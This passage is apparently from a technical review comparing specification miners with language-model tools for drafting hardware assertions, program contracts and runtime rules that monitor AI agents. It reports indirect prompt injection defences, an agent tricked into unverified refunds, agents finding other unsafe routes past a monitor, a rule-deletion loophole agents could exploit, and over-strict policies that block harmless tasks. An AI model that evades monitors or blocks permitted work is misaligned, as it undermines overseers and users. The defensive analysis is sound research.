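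AssertLLM's trivial assertions check simple facts such as the width of a signal, while GoldMine's are trivial because they duplicate one another. Spec2Assertion filters out simple facts in its second phase, which helps explain why none of its assertions counted as trivial. When Wu and colleagues switched that phase off for UART, the number of assertions rose from 54 to 180, but the number proven rose only from 17 to 19.

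Wu and colleagues also rated the importance of each assertion, mainly by how far apart its signals are in the design's network of dependencies. Spec2Assertion's average rating was about 1.5 times GoldMine's when GoldMine's rating on UART was counted as zero, and about 1.2 times GoldMine's on the other three designs. The ratings include assertions that JasperGold could not prove.

All these figures come from the Spec2Assertion paper itself, and the tools had different inputs. GoldMine used the code and its simulated behaviour, while Spec2Assertion used a description of the intended behaviour. An engineer could use Spec2Assertion before any code exists, but it would have little to work from if the chip lacked a good specification document.

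### AssertionBench and AssertMiner

AssertionBench gives language models the source code without the specification document, the same kind of evidence GoldMine uses. Pulavarthi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, CodeLlama 2 and Llama 3 70B for assertions about 100 designs. The prompt contained one or five small example designs, with assertions from GoldMine and HARM, a miner based on templates and hints.

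No model averaged more than 44% valid assertions. Up to 63% had a counterexample, and up to 33% had syntax errors even after GPT-3.5 had tried to correct them. More examples did not always help. Llama 3's share of valid assertions fell from 31% with one example to 24% with five.

The benchmark does not measure the two miners' performance. They only supplied examples, and JasperGold had already verified every one, so the miners would score 100% on those examples by construction. The models are also old, and few of the assertions span several clock cycles.

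Another team, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), reran Spec2Assertion and AssertLLM as baselines for their own tool in *AssertMiner*, using four designs and GPT-4o throughout. JasperGold proved 52% of Spec2Assertion's assertions and 49% of AssertLLM's, a much smaller gap than the 25% and 16% in Wu and colleagues' totals.

Lyu and colleagues also measured coverage, roughly the share of the design that the proven assertions involve. On the I2C controller, branch coverage was 88% for Spec2Assertion and 80% for AssertLLM. The researchers then inserted small faults into three of the designs to see whether the assertions would catch them. Both tools' assertions often missed the faults. On the I2C controller they caught almost none, even though they involved most of the design.

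AssertMiner tries to improve on this by writing assertions for the modules inside a chip, which the specification document often describes only vaguely. It extracts the modules' inputs, outputs and connections from the code, and a language model infers from these what each module should do. In one example, an assertion inside the faulty module failed after two clock cycles, compared with ten for an assertion on the whole chip. Adding AssertMiner's assertions to those of the other tools increased the number of faults caught. Lyu and colleagues did not test a classical miner.

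### How Daikon and Houdini infer contracts

A program contract specifies what must be true when a call begins and when it ends. In the Java Modeling Language (JML), a "requires" clause gives the precondition and an "ensures" clause gives the postcondition. A contract for the shop's refund function could require a positive amount and ensure that the customer receives no more than the purchase price. It could not directly require an earlier call to the identity tool, but the program could store that call's result in a variable, and the precondition could refer to that variable.

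Daikon and Houdini both start with many candidate conditions and discard the false ones. *SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical template for these candidates as "variable, operator, variable". For a method with inputs x and y, the candidates include x > y and x < y.

Daikon and Houdini discard candidates differently. Daikon runs the program, records the values of its variables and removes each candidate that some run violates. Houdini passes the candidates to a verifier, which tries to prove them for all possible inputs. Houdini then removes the ones the verifier refutes and repeats until the rest pass.

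Suppose a method returns the absolute value of a number, and the tests call it with 2, 5 and 7. The candidate "result = input" is true in all three runs, so Daikon keeps it. Houdini's verifier also covers negative inputs, so it refutes the candidate.

### SpecGen

SpecGen, from 2024, was an early language-model system for writing JML contracts. GPT-3.5 reads the Java code and drafts a contract, which a verifier checks. If the check fails, GPT-3.5 uses the error message to revise the draft, for up to ten rounds. If the contract still fails, a program makes small changes to it, such as replacing < with ≤ or "for all" with "there exists", until a version passes.

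Ma and colleagues tested SpecGen, Houdini and Daikon on 385 programs. The verifier accepted a contract from SpecGen for 279 programs, from Houdini for 98 and from Daikon for 72. But SpecGen had ten attempts at each program. Its success rates for the separate groups of programs imply about 190 successes in a typical single attempt, which is still almost twice Houdini's total.

Fifteen doctoral students also rated the contracts for 15 programs that all three tools could handle. On a scale from 1 to 5, SpecGen averaged 4.54 and both miners averaged 2.32. Contracts written by experts averaged 4.83.

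### Spec-Harness and the reversed ranking

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, repeated the comparison with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used two benchmarks, SpecGenBench, which contains 120 of the programs from the SpecGen study, and FormalBench, with 662 Java methods. This time Houdini came first. These are the numbers of SpecGenBench programs for which each tool produced a contract that passed the verifier:

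| Tool | Ma and colleagues | Misu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGen | 100 | 82 |
| Houdini | 42 | 113 |
| Daikon | 21 | 34 |

SpecGen's 82 comes from its best combination of prompt and model. The fall from 100 may partly reflect stricter conditions. Misu and colleagues did not give SpecGen ten attempts at each program, and they stopped the verifier after five minutes instead of 30. They also gave every class and method a neutral name, so that a model could not infer what a method does from a name such as "BinarySearch". These changes do not explain Houdini's rise from 42 to 113.

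Passing the verifier was a poor measure of success. Of the 14,936 contracts that passed, across all tools and configurations, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases the output was the original program with no contract, which the verifier accepts automatically. Another 5.6% came with code that the model had changed. One combination of prompt and model passed the verifier on 38.5% of FormalBench without writing any contracts.

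Misu and colleagues therefore measured what each contract allows and forbids. Let ψ be the precondition and φ the postcondition. For an input *i* with correct output *o*, ψ(i) → φ(i, o) should be true. For a wrong output *o′*, ψ(i) → φ(i, o′) should be false, which means that the precondition permits the input and the postcondition rules out the output. Postcondition correctness is the share of correct outputs that a contract accepts, and postcondition completeness is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Both exclude cases the verifier could not decide.

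Misu and colleagues generated wrong outputs for whole numbers by changing the correct output by 1 or 2 in either direction or replacing it with 0. For the absolute value of −3, this gives 1, 2, 4, 5 and 0. The postcondition "result ≥ 0" accepts the correct output 3 and all five wrong ones, so its completeness on this input is zero. The postcondition "result = input or result = −input" rejects all five and scores the maximum, although it would also accept the wrong output −3.

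In the next table, a contract is adequate if it passes at least three quarters of each kind of check. All figures are shares of the whole benchmark.

| Tool | SpecGenBench, verified | SpecGenBench, adequate | FormalBench, verified | FormalBench, adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 94% | 2% | 67% | 0% |
| Daikon | 28% | 2% | 24% | 3% |
| SpecGen, best configuration | 68% | 44% | 37% | 11% |

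Houdini's contracts mostly passed because they were vacuous. A verifier assumes a method's precondition when it checks the method, so that check never refutes the precondition. Houdini could therefore keep both x > y and x < y as preconditions, and since no input satisfies both, any postcondition follows. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. The benchmarks may have made this worse because they lacked code that called the methods, which would have let the verifier refute some preconditions.

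Daikon's contracts had a different weakness. Misu and colleagues report that a typical postcondition for the absolute-value method covered only three inputs from the recorded runs and limited the result to the outputs seen in those runs. The postcondition is true, but it allows any result for all other inputs.

Language models also wrote weak contracts. One contract for a method that swaps upper and lower case passed the verifier but placed no constraint on the result for uppercase letters. It also excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

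Two doctoral students judged 100 verified contracts, and their consensus matched the adequacy measure in 67 cases. The measure is therefore too unreliable for judging a single contract, but the gap between SpecGen and the miners is far larger than its errors could plausibly explain.

Coding agents do better than the fixed prompts. With only a verifier as a tool, Claude Code, Codex and an agent that Misu and colleagues built produced verified contracts for 86% to 90% of SpecGenBench and adequate ones for 52% to 60%. On a sample of 120 FormalBench methods, 68% to 87% of their contracts passed the verifier, but only 23% to 25% were adequate.

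Giving the agents their adequacy scores as feedback raised the share of adequate contracts. Codex's share, measured on test cases it had not seen, rose from 60% to 75% on SpecGenBench and from 25% to 41% on the FormalBench sample. Claude Code's share on SpecGenBench rose from 52% to 62%, but its share of verified contracts fell from 86% to 74%, because stronger contracts are harder to prove.

### Models that write counterexamples for a miner

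A language model can also work alongside a miner. Miners like Daikon keep a false candidate if no test contradicts it. *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples* (Balestra, Nolasco and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks models to write tests that would contradict such candidates. In the absolute-value example, a single test with a negative number would eliminate "result = input".

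The study took its candidate assertions from *SpecFuzzer*, which combines Daikon-style inference with randomly generated candidates and deliberate changes to the program. The models' tests eliminated at most 11.68% of the invalid assertions. Adding these tests to the inference process raised rule precision by up to 7% without reducing rule recall.

The model only proposes a test, and running the program determines whether the candidate is false. A bad proposal therefore usually wastes some computing time but doesn't remove a correct rule. However, at least 88% of the invalid assertions survived the tests.

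*Adversarial specification mining* applies the same idea to temporal formulas without a language model. Its tool, DICE, mines LTL rules from a set of tests and searches for new tests that violate them. For the shop, a tester could start a session after the greeting, pass the identity check and ask for a refund. If the agent issues the refund, the trace is a counterexample to "greet precedes refund".

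The same procedure could also remove a rule that the shop needs. If a tester persuades the agent to pay a refund without verification, the trace refutes "verify precedes refund", even though the agent was wrong to pay. Such a counterexample shows that the rule doesn't describe what the system does, so someone still has to decide whether the system or the rule is at fault.

### Evidence, hypothesis space and scoring

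Better tests alone do not seem to make Daikon competitive. Ma and colleagues wrote tests that covered about 90% of the code and added any counterexamples the verifier found. Daikon still succeeded on only 21 of the 120 SpecGenBench programs. However, SpecGen read the source code, while Daikon used it only to produce runs. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* removes much of this difference by hiding the implementation from the model. A comparison with Daikon under these conditions would show how much of the gap comes from reading the code.

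A tool's hypothesis space is the set of rules it can produce. One SpecGenBench method searches a list for two numbers with a given sum and returns their positions. Houdini and Daikon found only that the list exists and that the positions are not negative. SpecGen also produced the rule that the numbers at those positions add up to the required sum, which no template in Houdini or Daikon can express. Texada has the same limitation with temporal formulas because it searches only the ways to fill a given template, as *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) explains.

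A language model can propose more kinds of specifications than a template allows, so it can also make mistakes that a template excludes. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, asked a model for assertions about a small circuit that adds two numbers. Four of the 20 assertions used a signal that appeared in the specification document but not in the design.

The scoring method can favour either language models or classical miners. When the score counts proven assertions, a tool can do well by avoiding difficult rules. Mali and Karfa wrote two vaguer versions of the adder's specification. The model wrote 15 assertions from the moderately vague version and eight from the very vague one. JasperGold proved all of them, but they covered only 16% and 7.5% of the design, respectively.

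Coverage can mislead too. Mali and Karfa tested two recent language-model tools on two designs and found that between 22% and 33% of the assertions were vacuous but still counted towards coverage. *Path2Spec* (2026) similarly criticises systems that write program contracts, arguing that most aim only for correctness, which does not guarantee a useful specification.

### No direct test on the same traces

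None of these studies gives the same event traces to a language model and an LTL miner, and no published experiment appears to do so. İsık and colleagues came closest by giving a single trace to both small neural networks and an exhaustive search program. But those networks learned only from artificial traces and formulas, so they lack the general knowledge that might help a language model recognise the greeting rule as incidental. Janaka's developers also tried a language model and a solver on traces alone, but published no scores for the model.

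A fair test would give both tools the same log and atomic propositions and score their rules against a list experts compiled beforehand. It should check whether the rules are semantically equivalent to those on the list, and count vacuous and redundant rules separately. To measure how much documents help, the experimenters could rerun the language model with the manual added.

They should also repeat the test with neutral event names, as Misu and colleagues did with Java methods. If *greet*, *verify* and *refund* become *a*, *b* and *c*, the model can no longer use background knowledge that shops check a customer's identity before giving a refund. Any drop in its score would show how much it had depended on that knowledge rather than on the log. The test should also include some systems with unusual rules, where the same knowledge could lead the model to the wrong answer.

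## Rules drafted from a description of an agent and its tools: AgentSpec and AIR

A new agent has no logs to mine and often no written policy, but its developer has a description of its purpose and a list of the tools it can call. Several recent systems give this material to a language model and ask it for rules that a monitor can enforce while the agent runs. Most of these rules concern a single event, such as one command or message, and none of the experiments below evaluates temporal formulas.

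### How an AgentSpec rule works

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for such rules. A rule has three main parts. The trigger names an event, which can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The check is a list of yes-or-no conditions, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The enforcement then stops the agent, asks the user for approval, makes the agent's language model reconsider, or runs a predefined action. Here is a rule for a simulated household robot:

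```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The monitor stops the robot from pouring a liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. The rule is short because the check against that list is in `is_into_wettable_object`, a function written in ordinary program code. Whoever drafts a rule must usually write such functions too, and several of the errors described below are in that code.

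AgentSpec has no temporal operators, but the shop could still write a rule with the trigger *refund*, the check `!identity_verified` and the enforcement *stop*. The function `identity_verified` would have to search the agent's earlier steps for a verification, or read a variable that records one. The formal definition is unclear about whether the function could search earlier steps. AgentSpec defines each condition as a function of the whole run, but adds that a condition on an action needs only the current state and that action. In the implementation, functions written by a language model do receive the whole run.

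AgentSpec can therefore enforce (¬refund) W verify if the function is correct. But the order of events appears only inside the function, so a temporal logic solver cannot compare this rule with another draft. AgentSpec can check an obligation about the future, such as sending a receipt after every refund, at the end of the task.

### What OpenAI o1 drafted

Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI o1 to draft rules for three agents: one that writes and runs code, the household robot and a self-driving car. For each agent, they gave o1 a description, a list of its tools and three sample rules with the code for their conditions. For the first two, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases in a benchmark and used the rest for testing.

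o1 did not have to work out what to forbid. The requirements for the code agent came from the benchmark's own risk descriptions, and those for the car from six driving rules. For the robot, Wang and colleagues summarised the benchmark's risks in ten guidelines, such as "Do not place objects that cannot be heated on a stove burner". The task was to turn each requirement into a trigger and a check that worked.

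| Agent | Risky cases | Given as examples | Drafted rules | Unseen risky cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 75 | 25 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 250 | 25 | 10 | 95.56% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 0 | 6 | 62.5% (5 of 8) |

The unseen cases for the code agent were probably not very different from the examples. The benchmark has 25 kinds of risk with 30 cases each, so 75 examples are enough to include three of each kind. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports that the cases within one kind are very similar. The robot's guidelines summarise the benchmark that supplied its test cases, which may also have helped.

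### A "precision" that looks like recall

The paper reports a "precision" of 95.56% and a "recall" of 70.96% for the robot. But it defines the first figure as the share of unseen risky cases that the rules stopped, which is alarm recall. It also says that the second figure became possible because the benchmark includes harmless tasks, which are needed to measure alarm precision but not alarm recall.

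The precision and recall labels were probably swapped. Taking 25 examples from 250 cases leaves 225 for the test, and 95.56% is 215 of 225. If the rules flagged those 215 cases and also 88 harmless tasks, precision would be 215/303, or 70.96%. No whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%. The match could still be a coincidence, and one sentence in the paper suggests the labels are correct, because it attributes the lower figure to unsafe situations that the rules missed. If so, the rules missed 29% of the risky cases.

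The share of harmless tasks that the rules blocked can't be calculated under either reading, because the paper does not report how many harmless tasks it used. If it used 225, one for each risky case, 88 false alarms would mean the rules blocked 39% of the harmless tasks. At that rate, if one in a thousand of a robot's tasks were risky, only about one alarm in 400 would be genuine.

### Drafts that were too narrow or too broad

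Some of o1's rules covered little more than the examples in the prompt. For the code agent, a rule against deleting critical configuration files applied only to the files and directories mentioned in the examples, so the agent could delete similar ones. For the robot, the stove rule did not cover heating a kettle full of wine, which is unsafe. A rule about misplacing lit candles did not check whether the robot was picking up a lit candle.

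Other rules forbade too much. Given a vague requirement about the unsafe results of pouring liquids, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements. The share of risky cases stopped does not show that a rule is too broad, because a total ban on pouring would stop at least the 96 of 250 risky cases that the handwritten rule shown above stopped.

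In the driving tests, one scenario required the car to stay below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1's rule limited its speed only in the fast lane. Two more scenarios failed because the rule for traffic lights did not specify the right behaviour.

Even the successful rules varied in quality. o1's collision rule stops the car abruptly whenever an obstacle comes within five metres. The handwritten rule reacts to a vehicle within ten metres and sets separate distances for following, yielding and overtaking, so the car can slow down smoothly. Both rules prevented the collisions in the test and received full marks, although o1's abrupt stops might endanger a driver behind.

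A later system, AutoSpec, revises AgentSpec rules using traces that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

### AIR drafts repairs as well as checks

AIR is designed for harm that preventive rules have failed to stop. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a repair, the last two written in plain English. One rule for a code agent applies whenever the agent runs Python. It checks whether "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". If so, the agent must delete the copy and look for other exposed files. After the repair, AIR ends the task and has the agent write a guardrail, a second rule that blocks similar plans in future.

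When checks are written in English, the drafter doesn't have to list every sensitive file, because the agent's language model (GPT-5 in these experiments) decides what counts as sensitive each time it applies the rule. In tests with handwritten rules, the checks made harmless tasks 44% slower for a household robot and 40% slower for an agent that operates a web browser.

Xiao and colleagues also tested rules drafted by GPT-5. They gave it each agent's description and tools, three sample rules written by developers, and 20 to 25 examples of risky tasks. GPT-5 wrote 20 to 25 rules per agent, and nobody corrected them. The table gives shares of all incidents, detected or not, recalculated where the paper counts only detected incidents. The last column comes from a separate run with handwritten rules.

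| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence blocked | Detected, handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 557 | 85% | – | 91% | 96% |
| Household robot | 149 | 96% | 85% | 87% | 100% |
| Browser | 44 | 89% | 75% | 80% | 94% |

Xiao and colleagues give no repair rate for the code agent because many of its incidents were irreversible. They report that AIR blocked 91% of recurrences for this agent, which is odd because AIR detected only 85% of incidents and is supposed to write a guardrail only after detecting one.

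The drafted rules trailed the handwritten ones by more on repairs than on detection. Handwritten rules led to repairs in more than 90% of incidents for both the robot and the browser agent. One reason for the gap is that GPT-5 drafted repairs the agent couldn't make, such as "restore deleted file", although its prompt included the agent's tools. A similar mistake for the shop would be a rule telling the agent to take back a refund when it has a tool for paying customers but none for recovering the money.

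Some checks were too specific and others too abstract. A check for "put metal fork in microwave" misses other dangerous objects. A check that the microwave may cause a fire hazard could apply to heating soup, and Xiao and colleagues warn that such wording increases false alarms.

They did not measure how often this happened. Their test on harmless tasks used the handwritten rules, which raised no false alarms in 50 household tasks and 35 browser tasks. The household tasks were well chosen because many closely resembled dangerous ones. In one, for example, the robot had to put a potato in the microwave, rather than a fork as in the dangerous version. But even for the handwritten rules, zero false alarms in 50 independent tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. The browser test adds little evidence because the agent completed only eight of the 35 tasks.

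### Scoring drafts against engineers' policies

The experiments with AgentSpec and AIR measure how the rules affect an agent, so they do not show how many of the necessary rules a drafter found. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, compared drafted rules with policies that security engineers had written. They used two real company projects, a human resources assistant and an assistant for a security operations centre. The language model took product requirements, design documents and prompts from the source code as input, and extracted sentences that define which inputs the assistant should accept or reject and which outputs are correct or forbidden. A second model call checked each rule.

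o1 did best overall, but its results varied greatly between the two projects. For human resources, it reached 53.3% rule recall and 68.6% rule precision. For security operations, recall was 19.4% and precision 26.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had perfect precision on security operations, but its recall was 2.8%, so it had found almost none of the rules. These models are now old, and the recall figures are for two sets of private documents.

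Kholkar and Ahuja report that security engineers deployed both policies after minimal changes. That is hard to reconcile with a draft that missed four fifths of the engineers' own rules, unless the missing rules mattered little or the reviewers looked mainly at the rules already in the draft.

GPT-4o then applied the policies to 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each assistant and classified 68% to 73% of them correctly. These accuracies combine harmful and harmless messages, so they do not show whether most of the errors were missed attacks or harmless messages that were blocked.

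### Blocked attacks and unfinished tasks

In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) present a system that defends agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. They note that a monitor can stop every attack by blocking every action, and they measure completed tasks as well as successful attacks.

In ActGov, GPT-5.5 drafts a policy from the tools' specifications, runs of ordinary tasks and records of attacks. The policy then goes through ten rounds of revision on development data. In each round, GPT-5.5 is given harmless actions the policy blocked and attacks it let through, and proposes small changes. Z3, a logic solver, searches for situations in which the policy would violate predefined safety properties. People also review the policy before deployment.

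ActGov's rules refer to a fixed list of facts about each tool call, such as whether a recipient's address came from the user or from an untrusted page. Some of these facts concern earlier events, so the rules can express limited constraints on the order of events. For example, one rule forbids the agent from reading the bank balance after a payment unless the user's task requires it.

The following results are for DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, a benchmark of changeable, multi-step tasks. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

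| Policy | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.5, ten rounds, human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, five rounds, no review | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Two other models, five rounds, no review | 28.3% and 31.7% | 0.7% or less |
| Policy developed on another benchmark | 10.0% | 0% |

All the policies stopped nearly every attack, so the last column hardly distinguishes them. The policy with the best security score prevented the agent from completing most of its work, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to strict defaults on unfamiliar tasks. The benefit of human review is unclear, because the reviewed policy also had a different drafter, more rounds and more development data.

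The 60.0% may be optimistic for a new deployment. Zhang and colleagues split combinations of tasks and attacks between development and test. Every completion rate on AgentDyn is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests that the test included all 60 user tasks. GPT-5.5 had probably seen many of these tasks during development.

How much a rule interferes with an agent's tasks also depends on what happens after a violation. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, had Claude Opus 4.8 draft policies from user requests and tool descriptions, with manually corrected policies as examples. They enforced the same policies on AgentDyn in three ways, and each reduced successful attacks to about zero. Ending the run at the first violation cut task success by 36.2%, and returning a generic warning cut it by 10.5%. Explaining the violated rule and pointing the agent to acceptable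 data raised task success by 6.5% compared with no defence. On another benchmark, some policies were too strict and blocked safe actions by one of the five agents tested.

Blocking unsafe actions can also fail to make a task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has replicated the study.

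AgentSpec reports completion rates on harmless tasks only for handwritten rules. These rules prevented every hazardous action in the household robot test and lowered the robot's completion rate on harmless tasks modestly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. A total ban on pouring would presumably lower it more.

The code agent's benchmark contains only risky instructions. In the test of the handwritten rules, the monitor flagged 333 programs written in response to them. Wang and colleagues inspected these programs and let 58 run because the code could do no harm, so even on this benchmark about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

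## Rules drafted from an agent's recorded trajectories: LogicGuard and TraceAegis

Running an agent produces execution traces, which robotics papers usually call trajectories. Unlike a description of the agent's tools, these traces show which mistakes the agent actually makes. Several systems give them to a language model and ask it for rules that restrict the agent's later actions. LogicGuard's rules are temporal formulas, while TraceAegis combines permitted orders of tool calls with conditions in English.

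### How LogicGuard drafts and enforces a rule

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses two language models. The actor, GPT-4.1, chooses an agent's actions one at a time. After each run, the critic, o3-mini, reads a simplified record of the whole run and adds or removes LTL rules for the next run. For each step, the record lists the action taken and whether propositions such as "the agent has a wooden pickaxe" are true or false.

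Every rule has the form G(state → X action), where *state* is a condition on the current propositions and *action* requires or forbids a particular next action. In the video game Minecraft, one rule is that an agent with a wooden pickaxe must not craft another:

G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

The critic may write a rule only if the rule's condition was true at some step of the recorded run. The critic looks for actions that the environment rejected with an error message, actions that wasted time, and states in which the existing rules left the actor with no allowed action.

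Spot turns each rule into a Büchi automaton. Two states are enough for the pickaxe rule. The automaton starts in a state that permits any action, and moves to a second state when the agent has a wooden pickaxe. The second state has no transition for crafting a wooden pickaxe. If the actor then proposes to craft one, the automaton cannot move, so the verifier rejects the action, reports the violated rule and prompts the actor to choose again.

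This form relates each step only to the next, so a proposition has to record any earlier events the rule depends on. The shop could write G(¬identity_verified → X ¬refund), provided that *identity_verified* stays true after a successful check. As with AgentSpec's functions, whoever defines the proposition then has to specify most of the temporal behavior.

The printed rules contain errors that a parser would not catch. One rule requires an agent to craft a stone pickaxe next if it is near a crafting table and has three cobblestones, two sticks and no stone pickaxe. Another requires an agent to craft a furnace next if it is near a table and has eight cobblestones and no furnace. An agent that is near a table and has eight cobblestones, two sticks and neither item cannot obey both. A third rule applies only when *obs_has_wooden_pickaxe* is true, but the list of propositions has only *obs_has_wood_pickaxe*.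 Unless this is a printing error, the rule's condition could never be true, so the rule was vacuous.

LogicGuard handles excessive rules in two ways. If the rules exclude every action, it falls back on a minimal handwritten set, and if the actor keeps triggering the same rule, it deletes that rule. Deletion makes sense for a rule meant to save time, but if it applied to the refund rule, an agent could remove the rule by repeatedly trying to pay unverified customers.

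### Household tasks and Minecraft

The household test used 100 short tasks from the Behavior benchmark, such as putting objects into containers. The baseline was InnerMonologue, a planner that feeds the result of each action back to the language model. It completed 47% of the tasks, and LogicGuard raised this to 72%.

LogicGuard got extra attempts in the comparison. The critic ran for up to two rounds, only on tasks the agent had failed, and its rules then applied to those same tasks. Gokhale and colleagues report no control in which the agent tried again without the rules, so part of the gain may come from retrying. The result also doesn't show whether a rule learned on one task helps with another.

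In Minecraft, the agent had to obtain a diamond from scratch, which requires a series of better and better tools. The second baseline, SayCan, ranks the actions that are possible according to handwritten rules.

| Planner | Runs that obtained a diamond | Average actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 0 of 5 | – |
| SayCan with LogicGuard | 5 of 5 | 45.4 |
| InnerMonologue | 4 of 5 | 45.5 |
| InnerMonologue with LogicGuard | 5 of 5 | 35.8 |

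SayCan kept exploring instead of making tools, and the critic's rules blocked exploration until the agent had the right equipment. Of the 20 rules printed for InnerMonologue, 12 prescribe the next action, such as crafting planks when the agent has logs but no planks. Together, the rules are closer to instructions for getting diamonds than to a set of prohibitions, which may explain why they help so much on this one task.

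Both experiments mainly measured task success. The paper also reports a "safety" result for Minecraft, where the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. A failed action is one the game does not allow, such as mining a diamond without an iron pickaxe. The verifier blocked another 15% of actions, so the actor apparently still proposed nearly as many bad actions as before. Neither experiment included an action that would succeed and cause harm, such as a refund to an impostor.

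### How TraceAegis learns normal behaviour

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded runs to detect attacks and malfunctions. It needs only the tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record this data.

One of their test agents reads a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. It first fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, then asks which departments treat the patient's symptoms, and finally fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order.

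TraceAegis learns from normal runs in three steps:

1. An ordinary algorithm assigns each tool a level based on its earliest position in any run, and lowers the levels until they are consistent. Tools that occur in both orders end up on the same level. TraceAegis then splits each run into units with one tool per level, so the example becomes "keywords, departments, orthopaedics" and "keywords, departments, psychiatry".
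2. A language model reads each unit and writes a rule for that single run, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". The rule has one condition for each tool call.
3. The model merges rules with the same tool sequence. "Knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and "arm pain leads to orthopaedics" become one rule with both symptoms. The prompt tells the model to keep conditions found in most runs and drop outliers.

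TraceAegis splits a new run into units in the same way. If a unit has a tool sequence that no normal run contained, the system reports an anomaly. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the inputs and outputs match the learned conditions. For example, a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department should fail this check.

The first step depends on a clean log. Suppose the shop's supposedly normal sessions include a single ⟨greet, refund, verify⟩ among a thousand correct ones. *Refund* and *verify* now occur in both orders, so TraceAegis puts them on the same level and splits the correct sessions into ⟨greet, verify⟩ and ⟨greet, refund⟩. A later session that goes straight from the greeting to the refund matches the second unit and passes the order check. The automaton miner of Ammons and colleagues would have pruned such a rare path, but TraceAegis ignores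 frequency when it assigns levels.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Liu and colleagues generated test data for the hospital agent and for an agent that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had a new, malicious tool sequence. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

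The next table compares TraceAegis with the same language model judging runs without it. The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, so those in the table were calculated from its reported precision, recall and accuracy, which imply 300 normal test runs per agent.

| Model and agent | Caught, model alone | Caught, TraceAegis | False alarms, model alone | False alarms, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
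| DeepSeek-V3, hospital | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hospital | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B, hospital | 76% | 93% | 52% | 36% |

TraceAegis caught many more abnormal runs, but in three of the five rows it also raised more false alarms. Even its lowest false-alarm rate in the table, DeepSeek's 3% on the hospital agent, would be a burden in use. If one run in a thousand were abnormal, only about one alarm in 36 would be genuine. The normal test runs also came from the same generator as the runs used for learning, so a real hospital's more varied requests might trigger more alarms.

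The order check was the more reliable part of TraceAegis for the purchasing agent. TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with a new malicious sequence, whichever language model it used. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs with a familiar sequence but wrong content, depending on the model.

Splitting runs into units before asking for rules made the rules much more accurate. Without this step, DeepSeek's false alarms on the hospital agent rose from 3% to 49%. GPT-OSS wrongly flagged 74% of normal runs and caught only 58% of abnormal ones, far worse than when it judged runs without drafted rules. In one example, a rule drafted from unsplit runs mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and one of its conditions omitted the oncology visit.

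Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The company's testers manipulated the agent's sequence of actions, for instance by making it write its report before verifying the findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such cases. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test.

### From a raw log to true and false propositions

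A labelling function has to turn a raw log into true and false propositions before a monitor can apply any of these formulas to it. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that the nesting of calls and the names of models in agent logs have a fixed structure, while user questions and model messages are mostly free text. They also warn that records with the same structure can have different meanings.

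For the shop, a program can read *refund* from the name of a tool, but labelling a proposition such as "the customer agreed to the return conditions" requires a language model or a person, because it depends on what the customer wrote. Even when propositions are exact, they can make a rule hard to state. LogicGuard generates its household propositions automatically and treats each object separately, so the critic would have to cover 24 arrangements to state that four plates must go into four boxes, one in each. Gokhale and colleagues report that this kind of limitation is the most common cause of failure.

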